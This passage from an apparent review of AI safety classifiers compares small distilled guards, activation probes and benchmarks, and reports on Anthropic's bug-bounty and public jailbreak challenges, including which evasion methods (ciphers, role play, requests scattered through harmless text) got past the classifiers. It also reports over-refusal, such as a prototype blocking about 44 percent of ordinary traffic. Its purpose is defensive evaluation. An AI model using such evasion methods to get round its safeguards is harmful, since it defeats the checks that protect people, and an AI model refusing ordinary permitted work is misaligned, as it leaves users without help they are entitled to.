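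Distillation recovered some of the performance lost to compression. Training the compressed model to match the token probabilities of an eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard raised its F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The paper names Llama Guard 2 as the teacher in one place and Llama Guard 3 in another. Llama Guard 3 seems more likely, because the student covers elections and defamation, which Llama Guard 2 does not.

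In English, the compressed guard had an F1 of 0.904, compared with 0.899 for the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B and 0.939 for the eight-billion-parameter model. Fedorov and colleagues report that it matched or beat the uncompressed version in five of eight other languages, but their figures show that it did so in only four. In French, F1 fell from 0.939 to 0.873. False positives are a larger problem. The compressed guard wrongly flagged about two to four times as many harmless items as the eight-billion-parameter model, depending on the language. In German, it flagged 13.5 percent of harmless items, compared with 3.2 percent for the larger model.

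The guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token on a Motorola phone, so it solves the memory problem better than the delay problem.

### Small guards of 2025 and 2026

Several newer guards save time by using encoders, which score the whole text in one pass instead of writing a verdict token by token. LeanGuard, the encoder from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, averages an F1 of 82.90 on GuardReasoner's tests. The smallest GuardReasoner, with about three times as many parameters, scored 82.05 and needs roughly a hundred times the compute because it writes out its reasoning. In a controlled comparison on one Llama model, training with the reasoning gave 81.35 and training on labels alone gave 81.42.

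LeanGuard's advantage was larger when both guards were limited to a 1 percent false positive rate. It caught 44.8 percent of harmful items, still less than half, while GuardReasoner caught 10.1 percent. GuardReasoner did worse because its scores bunch near 0 and 1, so they rank the items less finely.

Other encoders also trade some accuracy for speed. *GLiGuard*, from Fastino Labs, reports an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts for a model with 0.3 billion parameters. That is 1.7 points below the best of the larger guards it was compared with, but with up to 16 times the throughput. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports 0.019 seconds per request for one of its encoders, compared with 0.744 for WildGuard, but larger guards did better on replies and on multilingual text.

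Small generative guards have improved too. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 0.6-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 84.7 on English prompts in strict mode, 1.5 points below the eight-billion-parameter version. The much larger Qwen3-32B had already processed the smaller model's training labels. Small guards can also handle custom policies. Feng and colleagues report that their four-billion-parameter guard scored 88.2 on policies supplied at run time, compared with 88.8 for Google's Gemma 4 26B.

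*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes training student classifiers that don't need a graphics processor. The teacher model, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled about 97,000 public prompts in roughly eight hours. The team then tested the students on prompts the teacher had not labelled.

| | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Benign prompts flagged |
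|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

On an ordinary desktop processor, DistilBERT took about 24 milliseconds per prompt, and a quantised version of the Qwen student took 128. DistilBERT caught more harmful prompts than its teacher, but it also flagged twice as many benign ones, so it may simply be stricter at the same threshold.

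The most important step in training was giving rare categories more weight. About 68 percent of the teacher's labels were "safe", and only around 1,300 prompts concerned self-harm. When the team trained its cheapest neural student without this weighting, the share of harmful prompts the model detected fell from 49 to 26 percent.

### Probes that reuse the main model's activations

The probes in Constitutional Classifiers++ reuse the guarded model's activations, so they don't process the text a second time. Cunningham and colleagues trained one probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, using soft labels from a constitutional classifier fine-tuned from the same model.

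At each token *t*, the probe multiplies the list of activations ψ<sub>*t*</sub> by learned weights *W* and adds a constant *b*. The result is a logit, a score that is positive if the probe leans towards "harmful". During training, the probe averages the logits over the last *M* tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^\top\psi_{t-k}+b\right)$$

The team set *M* to 16. If one token has a logit of 8 and the other fifteen have −2, the average is about −1.4, so one odd token doesn't trigger a false alarm. In use, the software keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, which means storing only one number.

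The label *y* describes the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge it as it unfolds. To avoid penalising the probe for passing a harmless opening, as the loss for Anthropic's first output classifier did, the team gave the tokens different weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

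𝓛<sub>BCE</sub> is the binary cross-entropy, and *T* is the number of tokens. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Here are two invented replies with four scored positions each.

| Reply | Smoothed logits | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful after a harmless opening | −3, −3, 3, 3 | 1.55 | 0.06 |
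| Harmless, with one false alarm | −3, −3, −3, 3 | 0.80 | 3.03 |

In the first reply, the probe is right at every position, since the opening contains nothing harmful. Equal weights still give it a large loss, and training would push it to score harmless openings as harmful. With softmax weights, the opening barely affects the loss. In the second reply, the false alarm gets nearly all the weight, which is correct because one alarm is enough for the software to stop a reply.

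Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the computation required with a 27-billion-parameter model that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096, which is about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter guard needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

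On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more benign scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, because their scores were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. The final system, which human attackers later tested, uses the probe to decide which exchanges to send to the larger classifier. A probe only works with the model whose activations it was trained on, so developers have to train a new one for each model they guard. They also need access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model through a company's servers normally don't have.

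### How much soft labels help

Results from guard models give only weak support to the common view, repeated in *ADS-C* (2026), that soft labels are markedly more effective than hard ones. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ did about as well without soft labels. In HarmAug, Lee and colleagues tried making the teacher's probabilities softer or sharper, but hard labels gave the best results, so they used them throughout. With hard labels, both terms of the mixed loss have the same target for HarmAug's generated examples, so the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

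One reason may be that most guards choose between only two labels. A soft label for a photograph can show that a dog looks more like a wolf than a car. When the only options are "harmful" and "harmless", a soft label adds only the teacher's confidence. A large set of hard labels can convey much of that confidence too, because similar borderline items will receive a mix of both labels. Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 did gain from its teacher's probabilities, which also cover the harm categories, but Fedorov and colleagues did not test the teacher's hard labels separately.

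Soft labels can also limit unwanted changes when developers retrain a guard. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3Guard trained to stay close to the original guard's probabilities on harmless examples. At a matched threshold, it flagged 4.8 percent of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 9.4 to 13.7 percent for the other retrained versions. The original flagged 0.4 percent, so the method limited the rise in false positives but did not prevent it.

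### What a student inherits

A student learns the teacher's policy along with its judgments. Cruz Filho and colleagues' students have seven fixed categories, whereas Llama Guard 3 takes its categories from the prompt. A developer can ignore one of the students' categories, but adding another requires new labels and more training. The teacher almost never reported two violations in the same prompt. Of 25,997 unsafe labels in the main training set, 13 had two categories, so the students had almost no chance to learn which harms occur together.

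Some of the teacher's errors were easy to find. Llama Guard often missed personal information in a dataset made up entirely of invented personal records, so the team added the correct category to all 1,711 examples. It also marked about 240 prompts from two collections of harmful requests as safe. The team corrected about 150 of these using a smaller Llama Guard and the original dataset labels, and dropped the rest. These corrections made no clear difference to the scores. They were possible only because the team knew what the source datasets contained, and a developer labelling live traffic would not have that knowledge.

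The teacher and students were weak in the same categories. On harmful advice, for example, the teacher had an F1 of 0.416 and the Qwen student 0.419. Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to the category definitions, since models of very different sizes all scored poorly. But every student had learned from the same teacher, so inherited errors would produce the same pattern. Training one student on human labels for these categories would help separate the two explanations.

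Student models may copy a teacher's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared students with similar models trained without the teacher. Where distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, agreement often rose most on items the teacher got wrong. This may be partly because two competent models already agree on most correct answers, which leaves more room for new agreement on errors. The study covered image, audio and small language models, but no guard models.

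Lee and colleagues found that HarmAug's student and its teacher both did badly on harmful exchanges written as numeric character codes, with AUPRC below 0.5. The student may not have inherited this weakness from the teacher, since an encoder trained mostly on ordinary text could fail on codes anyway. After further training on WildGuardMix and 25 encoded exchanges, the student's AUPRC on such exchanges rose above 0.9, while the teacher still did poorly and took about twice as long to train. With so few encoded examples, the student may have learned to recognise only that one code.

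## How classifiers trained on generated data perform on real attacks and real traffic

Developers can test a classifier on data like its training data, on outside benchmarks, or on live attackers and users. A test set from the developer's own pipeline shows whether the classifier learned what the developer tried to teach it. Outside benchmarks contain unfamiliar wording and usually follow a different policy. Live attackers adapt to the classifier, and ordinary users raise subjects that the generated data doesn't cover.

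### Llama Guard on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The first Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.945 on prompts held out from its own dataset, but only 0.626 on ToxicChat's real user prompts, even though Inan and colleagues had put ToxicChat's policy in the model's instructions. Generated text can't explain this gap, because people wrote the prompts and labels in Llama Guard's training set.

Part of Llama Guard's drop comes from the benchmark. About 48 percent of the prompts in Meta's dataset are unsafe, while most messages from real users are harmless, and AUPRC tends to fall as harm becomes rarer. Two older moderation tools that weren't trained on Meta's data give a rough idea of the size of this effect. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764 on Meta's prompts and 0.588 on ToxicChat, a drop of 0.18, and Google's Perspective API scored 0.728 and 0.532, a drop of 0.20. Llama Guard's score dropped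 by 0.32, so perhaps 0.12 to 0.14 of that reflects its advantage on familiar prompts and a familiar policy, though differences in AUPRC can't be separated this precisely.

ShieldGemma was trained mostly on generated text, and its scores don't always fall on outside data. The nine-billion-parameter version had an AUPRC of 0.894 on Google's own prompts, 0.907 on OpenAI's moderation set and 0.782 on ToxicChat. The evaluation used OpenAI's definitions of each harm for OpenAI's set, but Google's policies for ToxicChat. The difference in scores fits the idea that a guard does better when it is given the rules behind the labels, but ToxicChat was difficult for every guard in these comparisons.

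### How policies affect comparisons between guards

In 2025, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compared guard models on seven sets of English prompts. The table shows F1 scores on four of the sets and the average over all seven. The separate averages for Qwen3Guard's two modes are calculated from the reported scores.

| Guard | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation set | Aegis | WildGuardTest | Average of seven |
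|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 79.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.3 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 | 75.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 82.1 | 70.3 | 54.2 | 70.4 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 71.5 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 91.4 | 88.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 86.3 |

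The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model and differ only in whether "controversial" counts as unsafe. Counting it as unsafe (strict mode) raises the score by 15.4 points on Aegis and lowers it by 12.5 points on OpenAI's set. A gap of this size between two guards may therefore mean only that one is stricter. WildGuard and PolyGuard resemble strict mode, with high scores on Aegis and much lower ones on OpenAI's set.

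Qwen's team suggests that benchmarks differ more on prompts than on replies because their designers treat borderline prompts differently. Some let these prompts through and rely on the main model to answer safely, while others want to stop anything risky before it reaches the main model. Designers have less room to disagree about a harmful reply.

Differences in strictness don't explain every gap. ShieldGemma scores about 35 points below WildGuard on WildGuardTest, more than twice the largest difference between Qwen3Guard's modes. ShieldGemma's policy has no category for privacy, which WildGuardTest covers, and WildGuard benefits from training data from the same pipeline as the test. ShieldGemma may also be worse at recognising disguised prompts, and the table doesn't show how much each cause contributes. Policy is less likely to explain why Llama Guard 4 scores below Llama Guard 3 on all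 seven benchmarks, because the two share a taxonomy.

Some scores are also higher because developers chose the best setting for each benchmark. Qwen3Guard's results use whichever of its two modes scores better on each one, and with either mode used throughout, it falls slightly behind PolyGuard. ShieldGemma has a similar advantage on ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset, because its scores there match those in Google's own report, which used the best threshold for each dataset.

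The choice of benchmarks matters even more in Chinese. Qwen3Guard averages 85.1 on Chinese prompts and PolyGuard averages 68.4, but one of the three test sets is Qwen's own collection on politically sensitive topics, a category in Qwen's policy that most of the other guards lack. Without that test set, Qwen3Guard averages 83.4, or 78.0 if only its strict mode is used, and PolyGuard averages 78.5.

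### Independent tests in 2026

BELLS-O avoids some of these problems because no guard developer took part in it. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including guard models and general-purpose models instructed to act as guards. They chose only clearly harmful or clearly benign examples for the content-moderation tests, so differences between policies should matter less.

Guard models did well on these clear cases. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode detected 94.9 percent of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. The best general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5 percent and flagged 0.3 percent, but it took almost four times as long per prompt. Qwen3Guard's result on benign prompts is weak evidence of how it handles harmless questions on dangerous subjects, which earlier tests on OR-Bench and XSTest covered.

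Generated test data can also inflate a guard's score. In an early run, a small Mistral model acting as a guard detected about 97 percent of harmful prompts, well ahead of the other systems. Its detection rate fell to 94 percent after the team paraphrased the prompts that an uncensored Mistral model had written, while no other system's score changed much. Even after paraphrasing, 20 of 24 systems detected a higher share of the generated prompts than of the rest, by a median of 2.8 points. This small difference suggests that a developer who tests only on generated prompts will somewhat overestimate a guard's performance.

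Waibl and colleagues disguised both harmful and benign requests with jailbreaks and labelled each prompt by the underlying request. Specialised jailbreak detectors had a median false-positive rate of 50.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for general-purpose models. One detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3 percent of attacks but also flagged 81.9 percent of benign requests in the same disguises. Hard negatives are supposed to prevent this kind of error, though here the misleading feature is the disguise rather than a suspicious word.

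Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised system only on its main task, so these figures don't show how Qwen3Guard or Llama Guard would handle the same jailbreaks. They also don't apply to every kind of attack. On prompt injection, the specialised detector PIGuard caught 92.1 percent of attacks with 0.3 percent false positives, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2 percent. But the general-purpose models had instructions to look for harm rather than injection.

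*TRACE* (2026) tests 18 guards on prompts and on AI models' written reasoning and final replies. The guards had particular trouble with encoded prompts. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged safe content far more often than they missed harmful content. In Qwen's comparison, however, ShieldGemma appeared too lenient. The nine-billion-parameter model's F1 on HarmBench implies that it missed about 57 percent of the harmful prompts. Different thresholds or policies could explain the contradiction, and developers would have to test ShieldGemma under their own policies to know which error to expect.

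### Paid attackers against the 2025 prototype

Anthropic's bug-bounty programme let attackers see an attempt fail and change it, which none of these benchmarks allows. Its 183 active participants knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for getting Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model, and nine answered more than six. When the team required the full detail of a helpful-only model, the best participant answered six questions across all reports combined.

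The prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. Blocking that much also leaves an attacker fewer ways to get past the classifier, so although the programme showed that the method could withstand a serious attack, it did not show that a usable version could.

The scoring may have made the prototype look weaker than it was. The best attackers reworded questions, which made the answers less useful, and asked for long replies that happened to include many of the points in the scoring guide.

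The software developer Simon Willison objected to the requirement that a single jailbreak get the model to answer every question. He argued that an attack that worked on only some of them would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic justifies the requirement by arguing that making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps in a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

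That calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The participants' results suggest the steps are not equally hard, since only four reports answered the hardest question while more than 30 answered the easiest. A real attacker could also combine several jailbreaks or find some of the missing steps elsewhere. Partial jailbreaks are therefore less dangerous than universal ones but still worth counting, as Anthropic later did.

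### The later version and the public demonstration

The later chemical-weapons classifiers cut the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. No single method of disguise worked on all ten questions.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refused conversations. They also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

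Testing a classifier on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show how attackers would adapt to it. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Participants had until 10 February to pass all eight with a single jailbreak, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*.

Participants in Anthropic's eight-level jailbreaking challenge did better than the bug-bounty participants. Within six days, one person had passed all eight levels, according to The Decoder, which cited a post by Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic. By then, participants had sent about 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that passes every level. By the end, four of 339 active participants had passed every level and one had found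 a universal jailbreak, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results. Successful methods included ciphers and role play.

The two groups spent a similar amount of time, so extra effort probably doesn't explain the difference. The demonstration, like the later classifiers, covered chemical weapons. If it used a version of those classifiers, participants faced a system that refused much less than the prototype did. The demonstration also had more participants and different questions. Any of these differences could have made success more likely.

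### Constitutional Classifiers++

In its 2026 tests, Anthropic gave some weight to partial success. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of messages the attackers sent.

| System | Attackers' messages | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand messages | Production traffic refused |
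|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The rate fell by almost three-quarters between the first system and the last, but that drop is based on very few vulnerabilities. At the first system's rate, 198,000 messages would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The number of messages is also an imperfect measure of effort, since an attacker may send thousands while developing a single jailbreak.

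Four of the 13 attacks on the first system got it to answer all eight questions at half detail, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. That system used the same design as the 2025 classifiers, so persistent attackers could break the design once its thresholds were low enough for ordinary use. Participants found one such universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

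Participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that made the third system answer every question in detail. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find one, using automated tools and considerable effort. A state or a well-funded group would have the resources for both, so a bounty programme can fail to find a universal jailbreak even when one exists.

An attack that gets past the classifiers may also leave the main model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on the older design that both scattered a request through harmless text and disguised the reply. They applied the same disguises to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly without a disguise, but 49 percent with one attack and 32.3 percent with the other. The difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggests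 that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### What refusal rates on real traffic measure

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any of it. Some of the queries they flagged may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so the false-positive rate could be lower than that.

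The paper compares this figure with the 0.38 percent of 2025, but the new design can't account for the whole improvement, because separate input and output classifiers refused only 0.073 percent in the 2026 tests. By then, the team had set the classifiers' thresholds to a stricter limit on WildChat conversations than in 2025. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than either of the two systems before it.

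A refusal rate doesn't show how many harmful messages a classifier missed. Counting them requires finding and labeling harmful messages in the traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a way to do this for a guard already in production. The team built test sets for six new kinds of threat from real traffic, kept them separate from the examples used to seed its training data, and added benign examples where the traffic supplied too few. These tests measure both missed threats and false alarms on real users' messages, but because of the added examples, precision on the test sets won't match precision in use.

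### Changes other than the data

In the successor to its 2025 prototype, Anthropic expanded the list of harmless categories, used more kinds of augmentation, reset the thresholds, and switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prototype's original CBRN topics, the improved method refused about 1.74 percent of traffic, down from 44 percent.

A higher threshold alone probably doesn't explain that drop, because it would normally let more attacks through. On a sample of the bug-bounty attacks, the prototype had cut the success rate from about 14 percent to 0.5 percent, and the improved classifiers reduced it further. Larger classifiers were more robust in Anthropic's other experiments, so the smaller model probably doesn't explain the gain either. Better data is a plausible cause, but the attackers had written those prompts to defeat the prototype, and some might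 have failed against any classifier with different weaknesses.

The 2026 improvements are harder to credit to the data. The exchange classifier used the same method of generating data, but roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities because it could read each reply alongside its prompt and used a larger model to judge replies. The later systems had newer classifiers and guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounty payments. To isolate the effect of the data, Anthropic would have to train the same classifier on the old and new datasets, match the refusal rates and give attackers equal time against each. The 2025 experiments on data quantity come closest, but they used recorded attacks, so they can't show how much longer an attacker would need to break a classifier trained on more examples.

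## What the disclosures reveal about coverage

Outsiders can't run that experiment without Anthropic's data, so they have to judge coverage from what a developer publishes. Coverage is the extent to which the training data represents the policy and the languages, formats and attack styles that occur in use.

A charity choosing a guard model for a counselling chatbot in Thailand would want to know how many Thai messages about self-harm each model's training data contains.

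### What a reader needs to know

The charity needs the policy text first, because guard models categorize the same harms differently. Inan and colleagues gave suicide and self-harm their own category in the first Llama Guard. Google's ShieldGemma policy puts instructions for suicide under "dangerous content", along with firearms, explosives and terrorism.

The charity also needs counts for each category, language, format (such as single prompts or long conversations) and attack style, and for combinations of these. A dataset could be 10 percent self-harm and 2.5 percent Thai without containing one Thai message about self-harm.

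Other useful facts are how many examples people wrote, which models wrote the rest, who labelled them and how often the labellers agreed. A random sample would let the charity check some of this itself. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 examples will contain about ten errors.

The table compares five disclosures. The Anthropic column describes the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, and "not given" means the item is missing from the paper's description of its training data.

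| | Llama Guard 1 | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard | Anthropic | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Category definitions | Category definitions | Category definitions, three severity levels | Example constitution | 13 kinds of harm |
| Counts by category | Yes | Test set only | Not given | Not given | Countable from the data |
| Languages | English | English | Shares for 13 languages | Not given | English |
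| Format | One prompt and one reply each | Half prompts, half prompts with replies | 41% prompts, 59% replies | Kinds mentioned, no counts | 48,783 prompts alone, 37,976 with replies |
| Attack styles | Not given | Not given | Not given | Kinds mentioned, no counts | 40,356 generated jailbreaks |
| Human and generated shares | Human prompts, generated replies | Only before selection | Not given | Not given | About 87% of prompts generated |
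| Generators | Unnamed Llama checkpoint | Gemini, version not given | Some named | Unnamed helpful-only model | Named |
| Labellers | Meta's red team | Three raters per example | Qwen models and people | Apparently the generator's instructions | Mostly GPT-4 |
| Agreement | Not given | Not given | F1 above 0.9 against human labels | Not given | 82 to 95% with people, on 500 examples |
| Access to the data | None | None | Some test data | None | Full download |

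Readers can check the answers only for WildGuardMix. The charity could download the dataset and confirm that it would be of no use to them, at least without translation.

### What the published counts imply

Google doesn't give category counts for ShieldGemma's 10,500 training examples, but it does for the 4,500 test examples from the same selection. If the team split the examples at random, multiplying the test counts by 10,500/4,500 gives a rough estimate for training: about 2,090 examples of hate speech, 890 of dangerous content, 840 of sexual content, 560 of harassment, 160 of violence and 90 of obscenity. Suicide and explosives can't be estimated separately because they share a category.

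Broad categories also limit what Llama Guard's counts can show. About 58 percent of its unsafe prompts (3,915) fall under criminal planning, which Inan and colleagues reserve for crimes that fit no other category. These prompts could be spread over arson, kidnapping, theft and many other crimes, or most could be about one of them. The weapons category covers guns, explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons but has only 166 prompts, and a reader can't tell whether any of them concern a biological agent.

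Qwen's figures are more useful to the charity. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2.53 percent of 1.19 million examples are in Thai, or about 14,000 prompts and 16,000 replies. The report's description of its data doesn't break the Thai examples down by category, so the number about self-harm could be anywhere from none to thousands.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but the report names only 13 in its breakdown. The others together account for about 4.6 percent of the data, or roughly 55,000 examples. (The report gives 5.64 percent, but its figures for prompts and replies add up to 4.64.) An even spread would give each of these languages about 520 examples, but the spread is probably uneven because the team translated its data into only 15 additional languages. For many of the 119, the guard may have had no safety examples and must rely on what its base model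 learned about the language.

Category counts from Qwen would also need their own accuracy figure, because the F1 above 0.9 applies only to the safe, controversial and unsafe labels. The team chose category labels by majority vote among its labelling models and reports no comparable score for them.

### Eighty-nine prompts about self-harm

The first Llama Guard's dataset has 89 prompts labelled as suicide or self-harm among 13,997. Meta randomly assigned a quarter of the dataset to the test set, which should therefore contain about 22 of those prompts, though the number could easily be anywhere from 14 to 30.

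Suppose that the test set has 22 and the guard catches 20, a recall of 91 percent. So few prompts leave a lot of uncertainty about the guard's recall on similar prompts in general. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible values:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed recall, *n* is the number of prompts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p̂* = 20/22 and *n* = 22, the interval runs from 72 to 97 percent, so the guard might miss as few as 3 percent of self-harm prompts or as many as 28 percent.

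The next table repeats the calculation for three larger categories, with invented results that keep recall close to 91 percent.

| Category | Prompts in the dataset | Expected in the test set | Caught (invented) | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 89 | 22 | 20 | 72 to 97% |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 42 | 38 | 78 to 96% |
| Controlled substances | 566 | 142 | 129 | 85 to 95% |
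| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 979 | 890 | 89 to 93% |

Even if the guard caught all 22 self-harm prompts, the interval would extend down to 85 percent. All these intervals also assume that future prompts resemble the ones in the dataset. They don't account for Thai messages, new slang or any other change in what users write.

The other 67 or so self-harm prompts went into training. Suppose that 2 percent of real self-harm messages take a particular form, such as a dare between teenagers. Even if the 67 were a random sample of real messages, there would be a 26 percent chance (0.98⁶⁷) that none took that form. The guard might still recognise such a message, since Llama 2 was pretrained on text about self-harm, but Meta's self-harm prompts would have contained no example of one.

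### Why a large count isn't enough

A million examples can come from a small number of ideas. Most of PolyGuard's training set is WildGuardTrain repeated in 17 languages. Augmentation multiplies data even faster. Ten transformations, used singly or in ordered pairs, can turn 10,000 originals into about a million examples. These variants can teach a classifier to recognize harmful content that has been disguised or translated, but they can't add types of harm that the originals left out.

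The number of independent starting points, or seeds, is more informative about coverage than the total number of examples. Qwen's team collected seed prompts for each category and asked language models to write more examples based on them, but its description of the method doesn't include the number of seeds. A developer could report that number and how many examples remain after removing near-duplicates.

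Another measure groups examples by meaning. The HarmAug team counted clusters in this way to measure how much variety its generated prompts added. But such a count treats a cluster with ten examples like one with a million. The effective number of clusters corrects for this:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of examples in cluster *i*. If 100 clusters are equally large, the effective number is 100. If one cluster holds 90 percent of the examples and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is only 2.2.

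The result depends on the encoder that turns each text into numbers. An encoder trained on many languages may put a Thai translation next to its English original, while an English-only encoder may put them far apart and make the dataset look more varied than it is. Simpler measures count how often word sequences recur, which reveals a generator's stock phrases but treats every paraphrase as new.

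A dataset can contain thousands of very different requests and still not cover the ones users send. A more direct way to check coverage is to take a sample of real messages and find the closest training example to each. If 300 of 1,000 real messages have nothing similar in the training data, someone can read those 300 to see what is missing. This check requires real messages, which developers often lack.

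Developers can also test whether a gap matters by leaving out one category, language or attack style, retraining, and measuring how much worse the classifier does on it. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on attacks that used transformations missing from training. If a classifier handles an unfamiliar transformation well, it doesn't need many examples of it. If the classifier fails, the dataset has a gap that the developer should fill, even if the dataset is large and varied.

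### What Anthropic's papers reveal indirectly

The example constitution shows what Anthropic intended its chemical-weapons classifiers to learn. It doesn't show how many examples each entry produced, or whether the generator covered every part of it. The bug-bounty system used a different constitution, which the 2025 paper doesn't print, so the example doesn't show how those broader classifiers divide up biological or nuclear subjects.

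The paper also includes the full instructions for the input classifier. They warn about harmful requests buried in harmless text, disguised as fiction or hidden behind substitute words, and tell the classifier to flag anything completely unintelligible. Anthropic evidently expected these attacks, but the instructions don't show how many training examples contained them.

Sharma and colleagues left examples longer than 100,000 tokens out of their experiments on scale, so the full training set apparently includes some very long texts. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on exchanges from red-teamers "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training". This suggests that the classifiers were trained on exchanges from other red-teamers, which would include some attacks written by people. Neither paper reports how many of these long texts or human-written attacks its training data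 contains.

### System cards and training summaries in 2026

The documents that accompany new models mostly describe training data for the main model, and only in general terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Its summary says that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some benign uses as a precaution and produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch. This description doesn't show which benign subjects the classifiers' training data covered.

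Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. Anthropic says they go beyond the system cards by assessing safeguards as well as models, so they would be a natural place to describe classifier data. The public copy of the August 2026 report is redacted.

*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, describes a combination of refusal training, safety classifiers and later detection of abuse. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations. Readers can't judge coverage from a list of safeguards like this, because two classifiers of the same type can be trained on very different examples.

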